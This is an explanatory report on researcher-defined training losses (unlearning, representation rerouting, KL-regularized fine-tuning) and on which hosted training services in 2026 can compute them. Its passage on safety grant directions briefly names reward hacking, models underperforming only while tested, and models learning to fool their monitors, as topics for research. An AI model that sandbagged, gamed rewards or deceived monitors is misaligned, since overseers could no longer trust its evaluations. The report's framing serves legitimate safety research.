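# Researcher-defined training losses for language models: unlearning, representation rerouting and regularized fine-tuning

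## Fine-tuning, losses and model internals

A loss function, or loss, is a formula that scores a language model's behaviour on training text with a single number, and training adjusts the model to lower that number. Most developers use a few standard losses, but some safety researchers write their own. Unlearning losses remove hazardous knowledge from a model, representation rerouting losses divert its internal states when it starts to produce harmful output, and regularized fine-tuning losses keep its behaviour close to the original while it learns something new. Computing these losses requires different quantities from inside the model, so whether a researcher can try one depends on what the model's owner exposes.

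### From a sentence to a weight update

A language model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a text. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", which splits into five tokens, one per word. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vector at every position using the vectors at that position and earlier ones, so the vector at "for" comes to carry information about the whole phrase. These intermediate vectors are called the model's activations, or internal representations.

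The last step converts the final vector at "for" into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and then the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, but the textbook's figure shows four, with probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

Researchers mostly work with the logarithms of these probabilities, or logprobs. The token "all" has probability 0.44, so its logprob is ln 0.44 ≈ −0.82. A token with probability 1 has a logprob of 0, and the logprob falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. Logprobs are convenient because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logprob is the sum of their logprobs.

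Suppose the training text continues with "all". The usual loss is the negative logprob of that token, 0.82. (Had the text continued with "that", the loss would have been 2.53.) A backward pass then works back from the loss through the layers to compute the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight in the model rose slightly. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that the layers use to transform the vectors. The gradient with respect to each token's score equals the token's probability, minus one if the token is the correct one. This gives −0.56 for "all", +0.33 for "the", +0.15 for "your" and +0.08 for "that". Training moves against the gradient, so the score of "all" goes up and the others go down, "the" most. If one small step on the weights raises the probability of "all" to 0.46, the loss drops to 0.78, and training moves on to the next example.

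The model uses the same weights for every input, so a training step that improves its prediction after "So long and thanks for" also changes its predictions after all other text, usually by a tiny amount.

### Fine-tuning, and who can do it

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines fine-tuning as adapting a model after its initial training by training it on additional data. Anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can fine-tune it with any loss they like. This is possible with open-weight models because their developers let the public download the weights. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders can fine-tune it only if the developer sells that as a service, on the developer's terms. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best open-weight models trail the best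 closed models by only several months.

Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model is expensive, so many people use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The original weight matrix W stays fixed, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W + B × A

B and A together have far fewer entries than a full matrix because they share a narrow dimension, called the rank. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8 and mentions matrices about 4,096 wide. A square matrix of that size has 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 256 times fewer. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports a reduction of up to 10,000 times on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

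LoRA can also save memory in safety research. Many custom losses compare the model in training with a reference model, a frozen copy from before training started, which would otherwise mean holding two copies of a large model in memory. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that switching off LoRA's added matrices gives back the original model, though this requires one more forward pass.

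### The stock losses

Supervised fine-tuning starts from prompts paired with the answers the user wants. Its loss is cross-entropy, the sum of the negative logprobs of the answer's tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the first two tokens of the answer, and p is the probability under the model being trained. In the textbook example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and then gives "the" a probability of 0.77 after "all". The loss for the answer "all the" is therefore 0.82 + 0.26 = 1.08. The prompt does not count toward the loss. In the *Loss Functions* documentation from Thinking Machines, a company that runs model training for outside users, the user multiplies the loss by 0 at each prompt position and by 1 at each answer position.

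Direct preference optimization, or DPO, needs a prompt with two answers and a judgement about which is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from an older two-stage procedure. In that procedure developers first train a separate reward model to predict human preferences, then train the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for straying from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution to the second stage: the ideal model gives each answer the reference model's probability, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled so that everything sums to one. The number β sets how tightly the reference model holds the new one. Solve that equation for the reward and it becomes β × log(p/q), where q is the reference model's probability for the answer, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Comparing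 two answers to the same prompt cancels the extra term. The reward model drops out, and what remains is a loss on the language model directly:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(better)/q(better)) − log(p(worse)/q(worse))])

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. At the start of training p equals q, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If the better answer's logprob then rises from −20 to −18 and the worse one's falls from −22 to −25, the bracket equals 2 − (−3) = 5. With β = 0.1, σ(0.5) is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47.

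The gradient of this loss carries a factor that shrinks as the model gets the pair in the right order: 0.5 at the start of this example and 0.38 after the change. That turns out to matter, since Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the factor could make the model's output degenerate. (Negative preference optimization, or NPO, an unlearning loss, depends on the same fading push.)

Reinforcement fine-tuning does without both target answers and preference pairs. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a service the company is now winding down, the user supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores answers. The service samples several answers to each prompt, grades them, and shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's worked example grades answers about a company's security policy. Half the grade depends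 on whether a yes/no/needs-review field is correct, and half is another model's score for the explanation:

grade = 0.5 × field + 0.5 × explanation

An answer with the right field and an explanation that scores 0.75 gets 0.875 overall. The right field with an explanation that scores 0 gets 0.5, and the wrong field with an explanation that scores 0.25 gets 0.125.

Turning grades into an update takes another formula. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, set out in full. Stripped of its stabilizing parts, the loss is

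loss = −average of [Aᵢ × log p(answerᵢ | prompt)]

where Aᵢ is the answer's grade minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For the three answers above the mean is 0.5, and the values of A are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The update raises the probability of the best answer, pushes down the worst and leaves the middle one roughly alone. The full version also caps how far one update can move an answer's probability. A user who writes a grader thus decides what earns reward, while the service decides how reward becomes a change in the weights.

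### Measuring drift: KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all possible next tokens, where P is the probability from the model being trained and Q is the probability from the reference model.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, and the reference model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" with probability 0.9 and "Sure" with probability 0.1. After fine-tuning, both probabilities are 0.5. "Sorry" contributes 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) = −0.29 and "Sure" contributes 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = 0.80, so the KL divergence is 0.51. It would be zero if fine-tuning had not changed the probabilities. Swapping P and Q changes the divergence to 0.37. Losses that penalize drift, including the one Elcock and colleagues use, often put the model being trained first, which heavily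 penalizes giving substantial probability to a token that the reference model gave very little.

### New data or a new loss

A developer may want a model to learn a task without changing how it answers anything else. Cross-entropy on examples of the task only trains the model to do the task. The loss doesn't depend on how the model answers a medical question, for instance, so it doesn't penalize an update that improves the task but spoils the medical answers. Kaczér and colleagues describe a model that was trained on code with deliberate security holes and then suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

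One remedy is more data. The user mixes ordinary questions with good answers into the training set and keeps the stock loss, which any fine-tuning service allows. The other remedy is a new loss with a second term:

loss = cross-entropy on the task + λ × KL divergence from the reference model

λ sets the weight of the divergence relative to the task loss. With λ = 0.5, an update that lowers the task loss by 0.1 but raises the divergence by 0.3 increases the total loss by 0.05, so training will avoid it. With λ = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary fine-tuning.

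Training on an added example with the reply "Sorry" pushes the probability of "Sorry" towards 1, whereas the KL term is smallest when that probability is exactly the 0.9 the reference model gave it. The KL term therefore preserves the original model's uncertainty and faults as well as its most likely answer.

A new loss isn't always better than extra data. Kaczér and colleagues computed their KL term on the task examples themselves, where it directly opposes learning, and it did poorly on an arithmetic task that required answers unlike the original model's. Carefully selected extra data gave their best results overall. Computing the penalty on unrelated text would follow the literal instruction more closely, but someone would have to choose the text.

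Unlearning research makes that choice explicit. The forget set holds the texts whose content the model should lose, say laboratory protocols for a dangerous virus, and the retain set holds texts on which its behaviour should not change, say general biology. A typical loss has a term for each:

loss = forget term + α × retain term

The retain term can be plain cross-entropy or a KL penalty, and α sets its weight relative to the forget term. Standard losses are inadequate for the forget term. Cross-entropy raises the probability of whatever text the user supplies, so it can train a model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the virus, but it can't directly lower the probability of the protocol itself. DPO can lower a text's probability, but only relative to a preferred alternative. The crudest custom loss is gradient ascent, which negates cross-entropy on the forget set so that training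 increases it.

### What a loss may need to read

A loss reads a quantity if the quantity appears in its formula. The losses in this field read four kinds of quantity, listed roughly in order of how much of the model a service would have to expose to provide them.

1. The logprobs of chosen tokens. This means one number per position, for the token that actually appears in the text, or a few numbers for candidates the user names. All the stock losses above need only this, although DPO needs it from the reference model as well. So do many custom losses. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* gives one for multiple-choice questions that ignores every token except the four answer letters. If the right letter has probability 0.14 and the other three 0.02 each, ordinary cross-entropy is 1.97. Rescaled over the four letters alone, the right one has 0.7, and the loss is 0.36.

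2. The whole output distribution. This means a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Chosen-token logprobs can miss a change: if "all" stays at 0.44 while the probability of "the" moves to "that", the logprob of "all" is the same as before. Exact KL divergence picks the change up, and it is heavy to compute. Elcock and colleagues had to cut the number of examples each processor handled at once from four to one. When the text is a sample from the model itself, chosen-token logprobs from both models are enough for an estimate.

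3. The activations. Kaczér and colleagues tested a penalty, LDIFS, equal to the squared distance between the activations of the trained and the original model at every fifth layer. If a two-number activation moves from (1, 2) to (1.5, 1), its contribution is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Representation rerouting belongs here, and so does representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which pushes activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random vector.

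4. The weights or their gradients. All training uses gradients to update weights, but in these losses the weights or gradients enter the formula itself. The simplest case is a penalty on the squared distance between the current weights and the starting ones, which under LoRA is just the size of B × A. A more demanding kind tries to make a model hard to re-train for harm: it simulates an attacker's fine-tuning steps inside the training loop and scores the model after the attack. Computing its gradient exactly means differentiating through the attacker's own gradient steps.

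## Hosted training services in 2026

Outside researchers without a GPU cluster have to train models on someone else's, which in December 2026 mostly means training open-weight models. OpenAI, which has sold three ways of fine-tuning its closed models, will stop accepting new jobs in a month. At least three companies rent out infrastructure for training open-weight models and let customers write their own loss function.

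### OpenAI's fine-tuning menu

OpenAI's customers chose among supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement fine-tuning. They supplied the data and a few settings, and OpenAI computed the loss. According to OpenAI's API reference, even the reinforcement method takes only a grader and hyperparameters, so customers cannot add a custom loss term such as a KL penalty.

OpenAI also let customers fine-tune only a few models. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that supervised fine-tuning worked only on GPT-4.1 variants and reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini. DPO also ran on the GPT-4.1 family. These models date from April 2025, and by mid-2026 OpenAI was steering users of its retiring models to GPT-5.6.

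OpenAI announced the wind-down on May 7, 2026. According to its *Deprecations* page, organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job could not start one from that day. On July 2, OpenAI also cut off organizations that had not queried a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Starting January 6, 2027, the remaining active customers can no longer create new jobs. The 60-day rule is especially hard on academics, because a group that finished tuning models for a paper in April and then stopped using them lost access in July.

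Models that customers have already tuned keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. For many of them, that date was October 23, 2026, when OpenAI was due to shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. These include every model that customers of the public service made with reinforcement fine-tuning. As of August, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini had no shutdown date, and OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice.

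According to Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), OpenAI's tuned models run only through its API, and users can't download or distribute the weights. When OpenAI retires the base model, researchers can't re-run experiments on the tuned one.

The wind-down applies to the self-serve platform, so private arrangements may still be possible. In October 2025 OpenAI began a private beta of reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, then its flagship, but OpenAI still sets the loss there. OpenAI is due to remove the August 2025 version of GPT-5 from its API on December 11, 2026.

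Google and Anthropic have also let customers tune closed models with losses chosen by the platform. Amazon opened supervised fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on its Bedrock cloud platform in 2024, and Google offered supervised tuning of Gemini 2.5 models on its own cloud in 2025. Such offers change within months, so these two examples are a poor guide to what either company allows at the end of 2026.

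### Writing the training loop for an open-weight model

Thinking Machines launched its programmable training API, Tinker, in October 2025. The researcher's program runs on an ordinary computer and calls functions on the company's servers. *One Year of Tinker* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) lists four: one generates text from the model, one computes gradients, one updates the weights, and one saves the state of training. The researcher's own code controls the data, the loss and the order of the steps.

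Fireworks and Together, two companies that host open-weight models, now sell services on the same pattern. Fireworks AI publishes a guide for moving a Tinker training loop to its servers, and Together advertises Together AI's *Together Post-Training* as Tinker-compatible. A loss written for one service should therefore run on the others with modest changes, which makes replication easier. (On Fireworks, as Fireworks AI explains, the servers send logprobs to the user's machine and the custom loss runs there.)

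All three services are for open-weight models only. OpenAI does appear on Tinker's list, but through gpt-oss, its open-weight family.

**Models.** Tinker started with 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama families. According to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025), the largest were mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen-235B-A22B. (A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its weights for each token.) By October 2026 Thinking Machines was describing a range from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and its price list, *Models & Pricing*, now goes up to Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion. The list also includes GLM, DeepSeek, Nvidia's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' own Inkling models. Two entries are base models, which have had no chat or instruction training and so suit experiments where existing safety training would interfere.

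Fireworks has ten models in the shared pool that most newcomers would use, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Fireworks AI's *Serverless Training*. All have at least 27 billion parameters. Tinker has models with 4, 8 and 9 billion parameters, which are better for trying a dozen values of λ cheaply. Together offers training for Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, among others.

The lists of supported models change quickly. On June 12, 2026, Thinking Machines retired every Llama model on Tinker, along with Kimi K2 Thinking, which it had added six months earlier. A researcher who wants to repeat a year-old Tinker experiment on the same model may have to do it elsewhere.

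Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker trains LoRA adapters and can't update all of a model's weights. The company argues in its documentation, *Tinker*, that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning for many important uses, especially reinforcement learning. That may be right for teaching a model something, but it doesn't settle whether unlearning with a small adapter can remove knowledge as thoroughly as changing all the weights.

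Researchers who need full-weight training have to use Fireworks or Together. Fireworks restricts its shared pool to LoRA but also rents out dedicated machines, on which it has offered full-weight training for models from Qwen3 8B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, according to Fireworks AI's *Own Your AI*. Together offers full-weight training on some models, including the Kimi line. It also runs a simpler managed service where, according to Together AI, customers choose supervised or preference fine-tuning and either LoRA or full weights. Like OpenAI's service, this one offers a fixed set of options, but for open-weight models.

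**Access.** Anyone can sign up for Tinker, since Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* announcement of December 12, 2025 ended the waitlist. Fireworks' shared pool is also open to anyone with an account, with a default limit of eight runs at a time. Fireworks' documentation describes its dedicated machines as self-serve, but a footnote in Fireworks AI's *Own your intelligence*, which announced general availability, says customers need a consultation first. Together AI's *The production platform for open weight AI inference* introduced custom training as a closed beta, and customers had to request access. Together now presents the service as a regular product.

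Tinker and the Fireworks pool charge by the token. A small experiment with 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each and four passes through the data uses 10 million training tokens. On Tinker that costs $4.40 with Qwen3-8B, $7.37 with the 117-billion-parameter gpt-oss-120b and $320 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Training gpt-oss-120b costs little for its size because Thinking Machines prices mixture-of-experts models by the number of weights they use per token, about 5 billion for this model.

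Generating text costs extra, and using a reference model can too. Thinking Machines charges the full training price for a forward pass that a training client runs without a backward pass, so a loss that recomputes the reference model's logprobs this way at every step would double the training bill. If the text is fixed, the researcher can avoid most of the extra cost by computing the logprobs once and storing them.

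Together bills by the GPU-minute, and only while the machines are ready for use. Several LoRA experiments can share one reservation, so a researcher with many small runs can spread the cost, but a single short run may be poor value.

**Exporting trained weights.** Tinker users can download their trained adapter or upload it to Hugging Face, and Thinking Machines Lab's *tinker checkpoint* documents the commands. Together also lets customers download weights and run them anywhere. Fireworks users first promote a saved adapter to a model in their account, and Fireworks AI's *firectl model download* gives the command for downloading models.

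For safety research, being able to export the trained adapter may matter as much as the choice of loss. Anyone with the adapter and the public base weights can run the model on their own hardware, read its activations and try to undo the training. A group that claims to have removed a dangerous ability can let sceptics test the model this way, which OpenAI's service never allowed.

### Grants for safety research

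Thinking Machines Lab also offers Tinker grants for research and teaching. Research grants start at $5,000 per project, and classes receive $250 in credits per student. In August 2026 the company added a programme for safety work on open-weight models, with up to $50,000 in credits per project. At list prices, $50,000 pays for training on about 1.6 billion tokens with Kimi K3.1 Pro, or 114 billion with Qwen3-8B, if the project spends nothing on generating text.

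Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* suggests seven directions, and the company invites proposals outside them. Several concern making models safer to release:

- *Defence over offence.* Can fine-tuning improve a model's defensive skills, such as finding and patching software vulnerabilities, while barely improving its offensive ones? The proposed experiment trains a model on defensive work and then measures the gain on both sides. A gap between the two gains could be misleading, since an attacker might easily recover the offensive skill, or the model might be underperforming only while researchers test it.
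- *Filtering hazardous data.* Can a classifier find dangerous material in training data without discarding large amounts of ordinary science? The strongest test is whether a model trained on the filtered data really ends up less capable of harm.
- *Tamper resistance.* Can safeguards survive later fine-tuning, both by an attacker who wants them gone and by an ordinary user who wears them away by accident?

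The company also wants to know when emergent misalignment arises and whether ordinary fine-tuning could cause it by accident. A related question is whether a model that learns planning, tool use and specialist knowledge separately can combine them into a dangerous behaviour nobody demonstrated to it. Another research direction is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Researchers would look for early signs that predict it, and for models that learn to fool the systems monitoring them.

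The remaining two directions are measuring how far a safeguard degrades as an attacker uses more time, data or computing power to remove it, and testing whether small, cheap training runs can predict the results of large ones.

Most of this research doesn't need a new loss. Experiments on emergent misalignment, for instance, can use plain cross-entropy on unusual data, and estimating worst-case risk mostly requires the freedom to fine-tune a model for harm. Tamper resistance is the clearest exception, because some of its methods simulate an attacker's training steps inside the loss. The list doesn't name unlearning, but the company does ask how to tell an ability that is truly absent from one that is only suppressed, a question that applies to every unlearning method.

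According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grants*, successful projects get model access and support for up to six months. Applicants had until September 25 to send a one-page proposal. The company judges proposals on relevance, feasibility, simplicity and whether their metrics measure what they are supposed to.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) bar government employees from taking part unless they work for an accredited academic institution, which excludes the staff of government AI safety institutes. Credits expire after twelve months, and universities can't take overhead from them.

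The condition on publishing is the most awkward. Participants own their work, and whatever they publish must carry an open licence, but they need the company's written approval before publishing anything that draws on its materials or mentions the company. The terms set no deadline for that decision and don't limit the grounds for refusal. A paper about experiments on Tinker would normally have to name Tinker, so the condition probably covers nearly every paper the grants pay for, including any that report a flaw in the company's Inkling models. A participant's institution can sign a separate agreement that overrides these terms, and a group planning to test Inkling has good reason to ask for one.

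## Which losses an interface can compute

On Tinker, a custom loss function runs on the researcher's computer while the model stays on Thinking Machines' servers. The two machines exchange a few numbers per token, so a custom loss works only if those numbers determine its gradient. They mostly do for losses on the model's output probabilities but not for losses on activations, and code on the researcher's side can't change that.

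### The substitute loss

Thinking Machines explains the method in its documentation. The server runs a forward pass and returns the logprob of each token in the training text. The researcher's code computes the loss from those logprobs and then works out how much the loss would change if each logprob rose slightly. That gives one number per token, a coefficient. The researcher's machine sends the coefficients to the server, which runs the text through the model again and trains on a much simpler loss:

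substitute loss = c₁ × ℓ₁ + c₂ × ℓ₂ + …

where ℓ₁ is the logprob of the first token and c₁ is its coefficient. The server never receives the researcher's formula.

This works because of the chain rule. The model's weights affect the loss only through the logprobs, so for any weight θ

d(loss)/dθ = c₁ × dℓ₁/dθ + c₂ × dℓ₂/dθ + …

The server treats the coefficients as fixed numbers, so the substitute loss has the same gradient.

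If a text has two tokens with logprobs of −1 and −3, and the loss is the sum of their squares, the loss is 1 + 9 = 10. The derivative of ℓ² is 2ℓ, so the coefficients are −2 and −6, and the substitute loss is (−2)(−1) + (−6)(−3) = 20. The two losses have different values, but training uses only the gradient. If the first logprob rises by 0.5 per unit increase in some weight and the second falls by 0.1, both losses have a gradient of −2 × 0.5 + (−6) × (−0.1) = −0.4 for that weight. Raising the weight by 0.01 therefore changes the logprobs to −0.995 and −3.001 and lowers both losses by about 0.004, the original from 10 to 9.996 and the substitute from 20 to 19.996.

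The match holds only at the current weights. After every update the researcher needs new logprobs and new coefficients.

DPO fits this scheme. In the earlier example, the better answer's logprob had risen by 2, the worse one's had fallen by 3, and β was 0.1. Differentiating the loss gives a coefficient of −0.038 for every token of the better answer and +0.038 for every token of the worse one. The server can therefore compute a DPO step as cross-entropy with a small positive weight on each token of the better answer and a small negative weight on each token of the worse one. Fireworks AI uses the same scheme, and its published example code for DPO treats the reference model's logprobs as stored constants. NPO fits too, because it also needs only the logprobs of the text's own tokens.

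Computing a custom loss this way requires an extra forward pass. Thinking Machines says this takes 1.5 times the computation of an ordinary training step (three passes instead of two, counting forward and backward passes as equal work) and up to three times the wall time, because of how its servers schedule the work. The bill probably doubles, since the company charges the full training price for a forward pass alone.

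Some losses don't need the extra pass. Gradient ascent on the forget set plus cross-entropy on the retain set is a weighted sum of logprobs, with coefficients of +1 on forget tokens and −α on retain tokens. Because the researcher knows these coefficients in advance, they can use the built-in cross-entropy with token weights, as long as the service accepts negative weights.

Two details can spoil an experiment without raising an error. First, a loss that jumps between values, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so every coefficient is zero and the model learns nothing. Reinforcement learning is the usual way around this. Second, the effect of λ and α depends on whether token losses are summed or averaged over a text. Thinking Machines' built-in losses sum them, while some other implementations average them. If forget texts have 50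 tokens and retain texts have 500, then with α = 1 the retain term sums over ten times as many tokens as the forget term. A researcher who copies α from a paper that averages will therefore weight the two terms differently than the paper did.

### KL penalties from a few candidate tokens

An exact KL penalty needs the whole output distribution. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) reports that storing it for the reference model takes 128 petabytes per trillion tokens with Llama 3's vocabulary. That is 128 kilobytes per token, or 320 gigabytes for a small experiment with 5,000 examples of 500 tokens. The probabilities from the model being trained would also have to cross the network at every step.

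Tinker lets a custom loss use several named tokens at each position, as does Baseten, another company that rents out a programmable training API. According to Baseten's *Training client*, its server can also return the K tokens to which the model in training gives the highest probability, so the researcher doesn't have to guess which ones to name. The obvious shortcut is to keep only the reference model's top K tokens.

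The shortcut has a systematic error. Anshumann and colleagues worked on distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one's probabilities, but the formula is the same as for a penalty on drift. They used the KL divergence with the reference model first, the sum of Q × log(Q/P), often called forward KL. Its gradient with respect to each token's score is simply P − Q, so the push vanishes when the two models agree. With only the top K tokens, the gradient becomes

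(sum of Q over the kept tokens) × P − Q

with Q set to zero for the dropped tokens.

In the earlier four-token example, if the reference model and the model in training both assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that", the true gradient is zero. If the loss keeps only the reference probabilities for "all" and "the", which sum to 0.77, the gradient becomes 0.77 × 0.44 − 0.44 = −0.10 for "all", −0.08 for "the", +0.12 for "your" and +0.06 for "that". The penalty is meant to prevent drift, but training on it now raises "all" to 0.57 and "the" to 0.43 and lowers the other two to zero.

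A simple fix is to lump the dropped tokens into one outcome, with probability 1 − 0.77 = 0.23 in both models. The researcher can compute this probability from the kept tokens, so the fix needs no further access. The lumped divergence has zero gradient when the models agree, but it misses any change inside the lump. If the dropped tokens "your" and "that" swap probabilities, the true divergence is 0.044 and the lumped divergence is still zero. The lumped divergence is a lower bound on the true one.

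Anshumann and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model to imitate one with 3 billion, and measured the effect of using only part of the larger model's token distribution. Ordinary training without the larger model reached a loss of 2.81, and imitating the full distribution brought it to 2.75. Using only the top 12 tokens gave 2.87, which is worse than ordinary training. Using the top 50 with the rest lumped together gave 2.77. The best partial method was to draw tokens at random from the larger model's distribution, which matched the full distribution's 2.75 with about 12 different tokens per position. Random draws sometimes include unlikely tokens, in the right proportion, so their errors average out.

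The gradient computed from the top 12 tokens pointed 58° away from the true gradient and was 2.4 times as long. With the top 300 tokens, it was still 30° off. With 12 random tokens, the angle was 4° and the length was right. These measurements come from one batch on one small model, but it follows from the mathematics that using only the top tokens biases the gradient. I expect this bias to matter at least as much for a drift penalty, because the model starts at the point where the penalty should hold it.

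Zhang and Li (2026), in *Distillation with Errors*, reduced the GPU time needed to train on the full distribution. The gradient P − Q sums to zero over the vocabulary, so they draw tokens in pairs, one with too high a probability and one with too low, and push the two by equal and opposite amounts. With eight pairs per position, three models of up to 4 billion parameters scored within 0.2 points of full distillation on average across seven benchmarks, and training took 10 to 16% less GPU time. Drawing the pairs requires both complete distributions, so a researcher outside the server can't do it. A company that runs both models could, and it would have little reason to refuse a KL penalty because of the compute required. Fireworks AI already offers a top-K forward KL for distillation on its dedicated machines.

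### Imitating a KL penalty with samples

Forward KL has a convenient property that makes it available even to people who can't write a loss at all. Split the formula in two:

KL(Q‖P) = sum of Q × log Q − sum of Q × log P

Training changes P but not Q, so the first sum is constant. The second sum, with its minus sign, is the trained model's average cross-entropy on tokens drawn from the reference model. The KL penalty is therefore the ordinary supervised loss on the reference model's output, plus a constant. In longer answers, the same argument applies to each token given the ones before it.

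So a user of a plain fine-tuning endpoint can collect neutral prompts, have the original model answer them, and mix the answers into the training data. The share of these answers in the data plays the role of λ. The original model has to sample at its natural probabilities, because settings that favour likely tokens would change Q. The set of answers also has to be large, because repeated passes over a few hundred will teach the model those particular answers.

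The earlier reference model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" a probability of 0.1, so ten sampled replies will contain about nine of "Sorry" and one of "Sure", and the pushes balance when the probability of "Sorry" is 0.9.

Training on tokens sampled from the original model gives the exact gradient only on average. Suppose the original model gave "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, and fine-tuning has moved both to 0.5. The exact gradient on the score of "Sorry" is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. A sampled "Sorry" gives −0.5 and a sampled "Sure" gives +0.5, so one sample in ten pushes the wrong way, but the average is 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.4. When the model hasn't drifted, the exact gradient is zero, yet each sample still gives −0.1 or +0.9. The standard deviation is 0.3 per sample in both cases, and averaging 100 samples cuts it to 0.03. A researcher who can read logprobs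 avoids much of this noise, but a customer limited to a fixed menu of losses needs more data to reduce it.

The opposite direction, KL(P‖Q) or reverse KL, needs samples from the model in training and both models' logprobs for those samples. Its gradient is the average, over those samples, of log(P/Q) × the gradient of log P. (A further term averages to zero because probabilities always sum to one.) The coefficient for a one-token reply is therefore log(P/Q), treated as a constant. With P at 0.5 for both tokens, a sampled "Sorry" has a coefficient of log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 and a sampled "Sure" has log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. Raising the score of "Sorry" raises its own logprob by 0.5 per unit and lowers that of "Sure" by 0.5, so the average gradient is 0.5 × (−0.59 × 0.5) + 0.5 × (1.61 × −0.5) = −0.55. Because the gradient is negative, training raises the score of "Sorry", as intended.

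A KL penalty is easy to get wrong. Fireworks AI gives example code for reinforcement learning that adds β × (log P − log Q) to the loss for each sampled token. The derivative with respect to log P is β whatever Q is, so the reference model has no effect on the gradient. In the example above, the average push is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0, so the penalty doesn't keep the model near the reference. The logs would still look normal because the loss value would include the divergence. Thinking Machines recommends putting the divergence into the reward instead, where it is treated as a constant, and warns that the KL term in the original GRPO method is mathematically inconsistent.

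### Why activation losses are out of reach

Representation rerouting and RMU have activations in their formulas, and logprobs can't replace them. A model with two weights is enough to prove it. The model multiplies its input by the first weight to get a hidden value, then multiplies the hidden value by the second weight to get its output:

| Weights | Input | Hidden value | Output | Squared distance of hidden value from 10 |
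|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 64 |
| 4 and 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 36 |

The activation loss is the squared distance in the last column, which is 64 for one model and 36 for the other. The two models have equal outputs, so any formula that uses only outputs, or logprobs computed from them, gives both the same number. Adding prompts doesn't separate the models, because both multiply every input by 6.

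Besides having the wrong value, the substitute loss can't match the activation loss's gradients, which are all that training needs. At weights 2 and 3, the activation loss has a gradient of 2 × (2 − 10) = −16 for the first weight and 0 for the second, which comes after the hidden value. The output's gradients for the same weights are 3 and 2. A loss on the output multiplies both by the same number, so it moves both weights or neither and can't produce −16 and 0.

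Large models can also change internally without changing their outputs. In a layer of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and block negative ones, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it changes the neuron's activation but no output. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves the stronger result that two models can have a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero even when no linear transformation turns one model's internal representations into the other's. The paper also reports dissimilar representations in real image classifiers that assign high probability to the same labels.

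These results show that activations can change while outputs stay the same, but not that they usually do. A fine-tuned model that started as a copy of the reference model probably keeps much of its internal structure, so a small KL divergence may well come with small changes in activations. But a researcher who wants to change activations in a specific way, as RMU and rerouting do, needs access to them.

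### An interface that would suffice

The substitute loss extends to activations without any new mathematics. The server would return the activations at chosen layers along with the logprobs. The researcher's machine would differentiate the loss with respect to both and send back a coefficient for each number, and the server would train on

substitute loss = sum of c × logprob + sum of v × activation

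In the toy model, the hidden value is 2 and its coefficient v is −16, so the substitute loss is −32. Its gradient is −16 for the first weight and 0 for the second, which exactly matches the gradient of the original loss.

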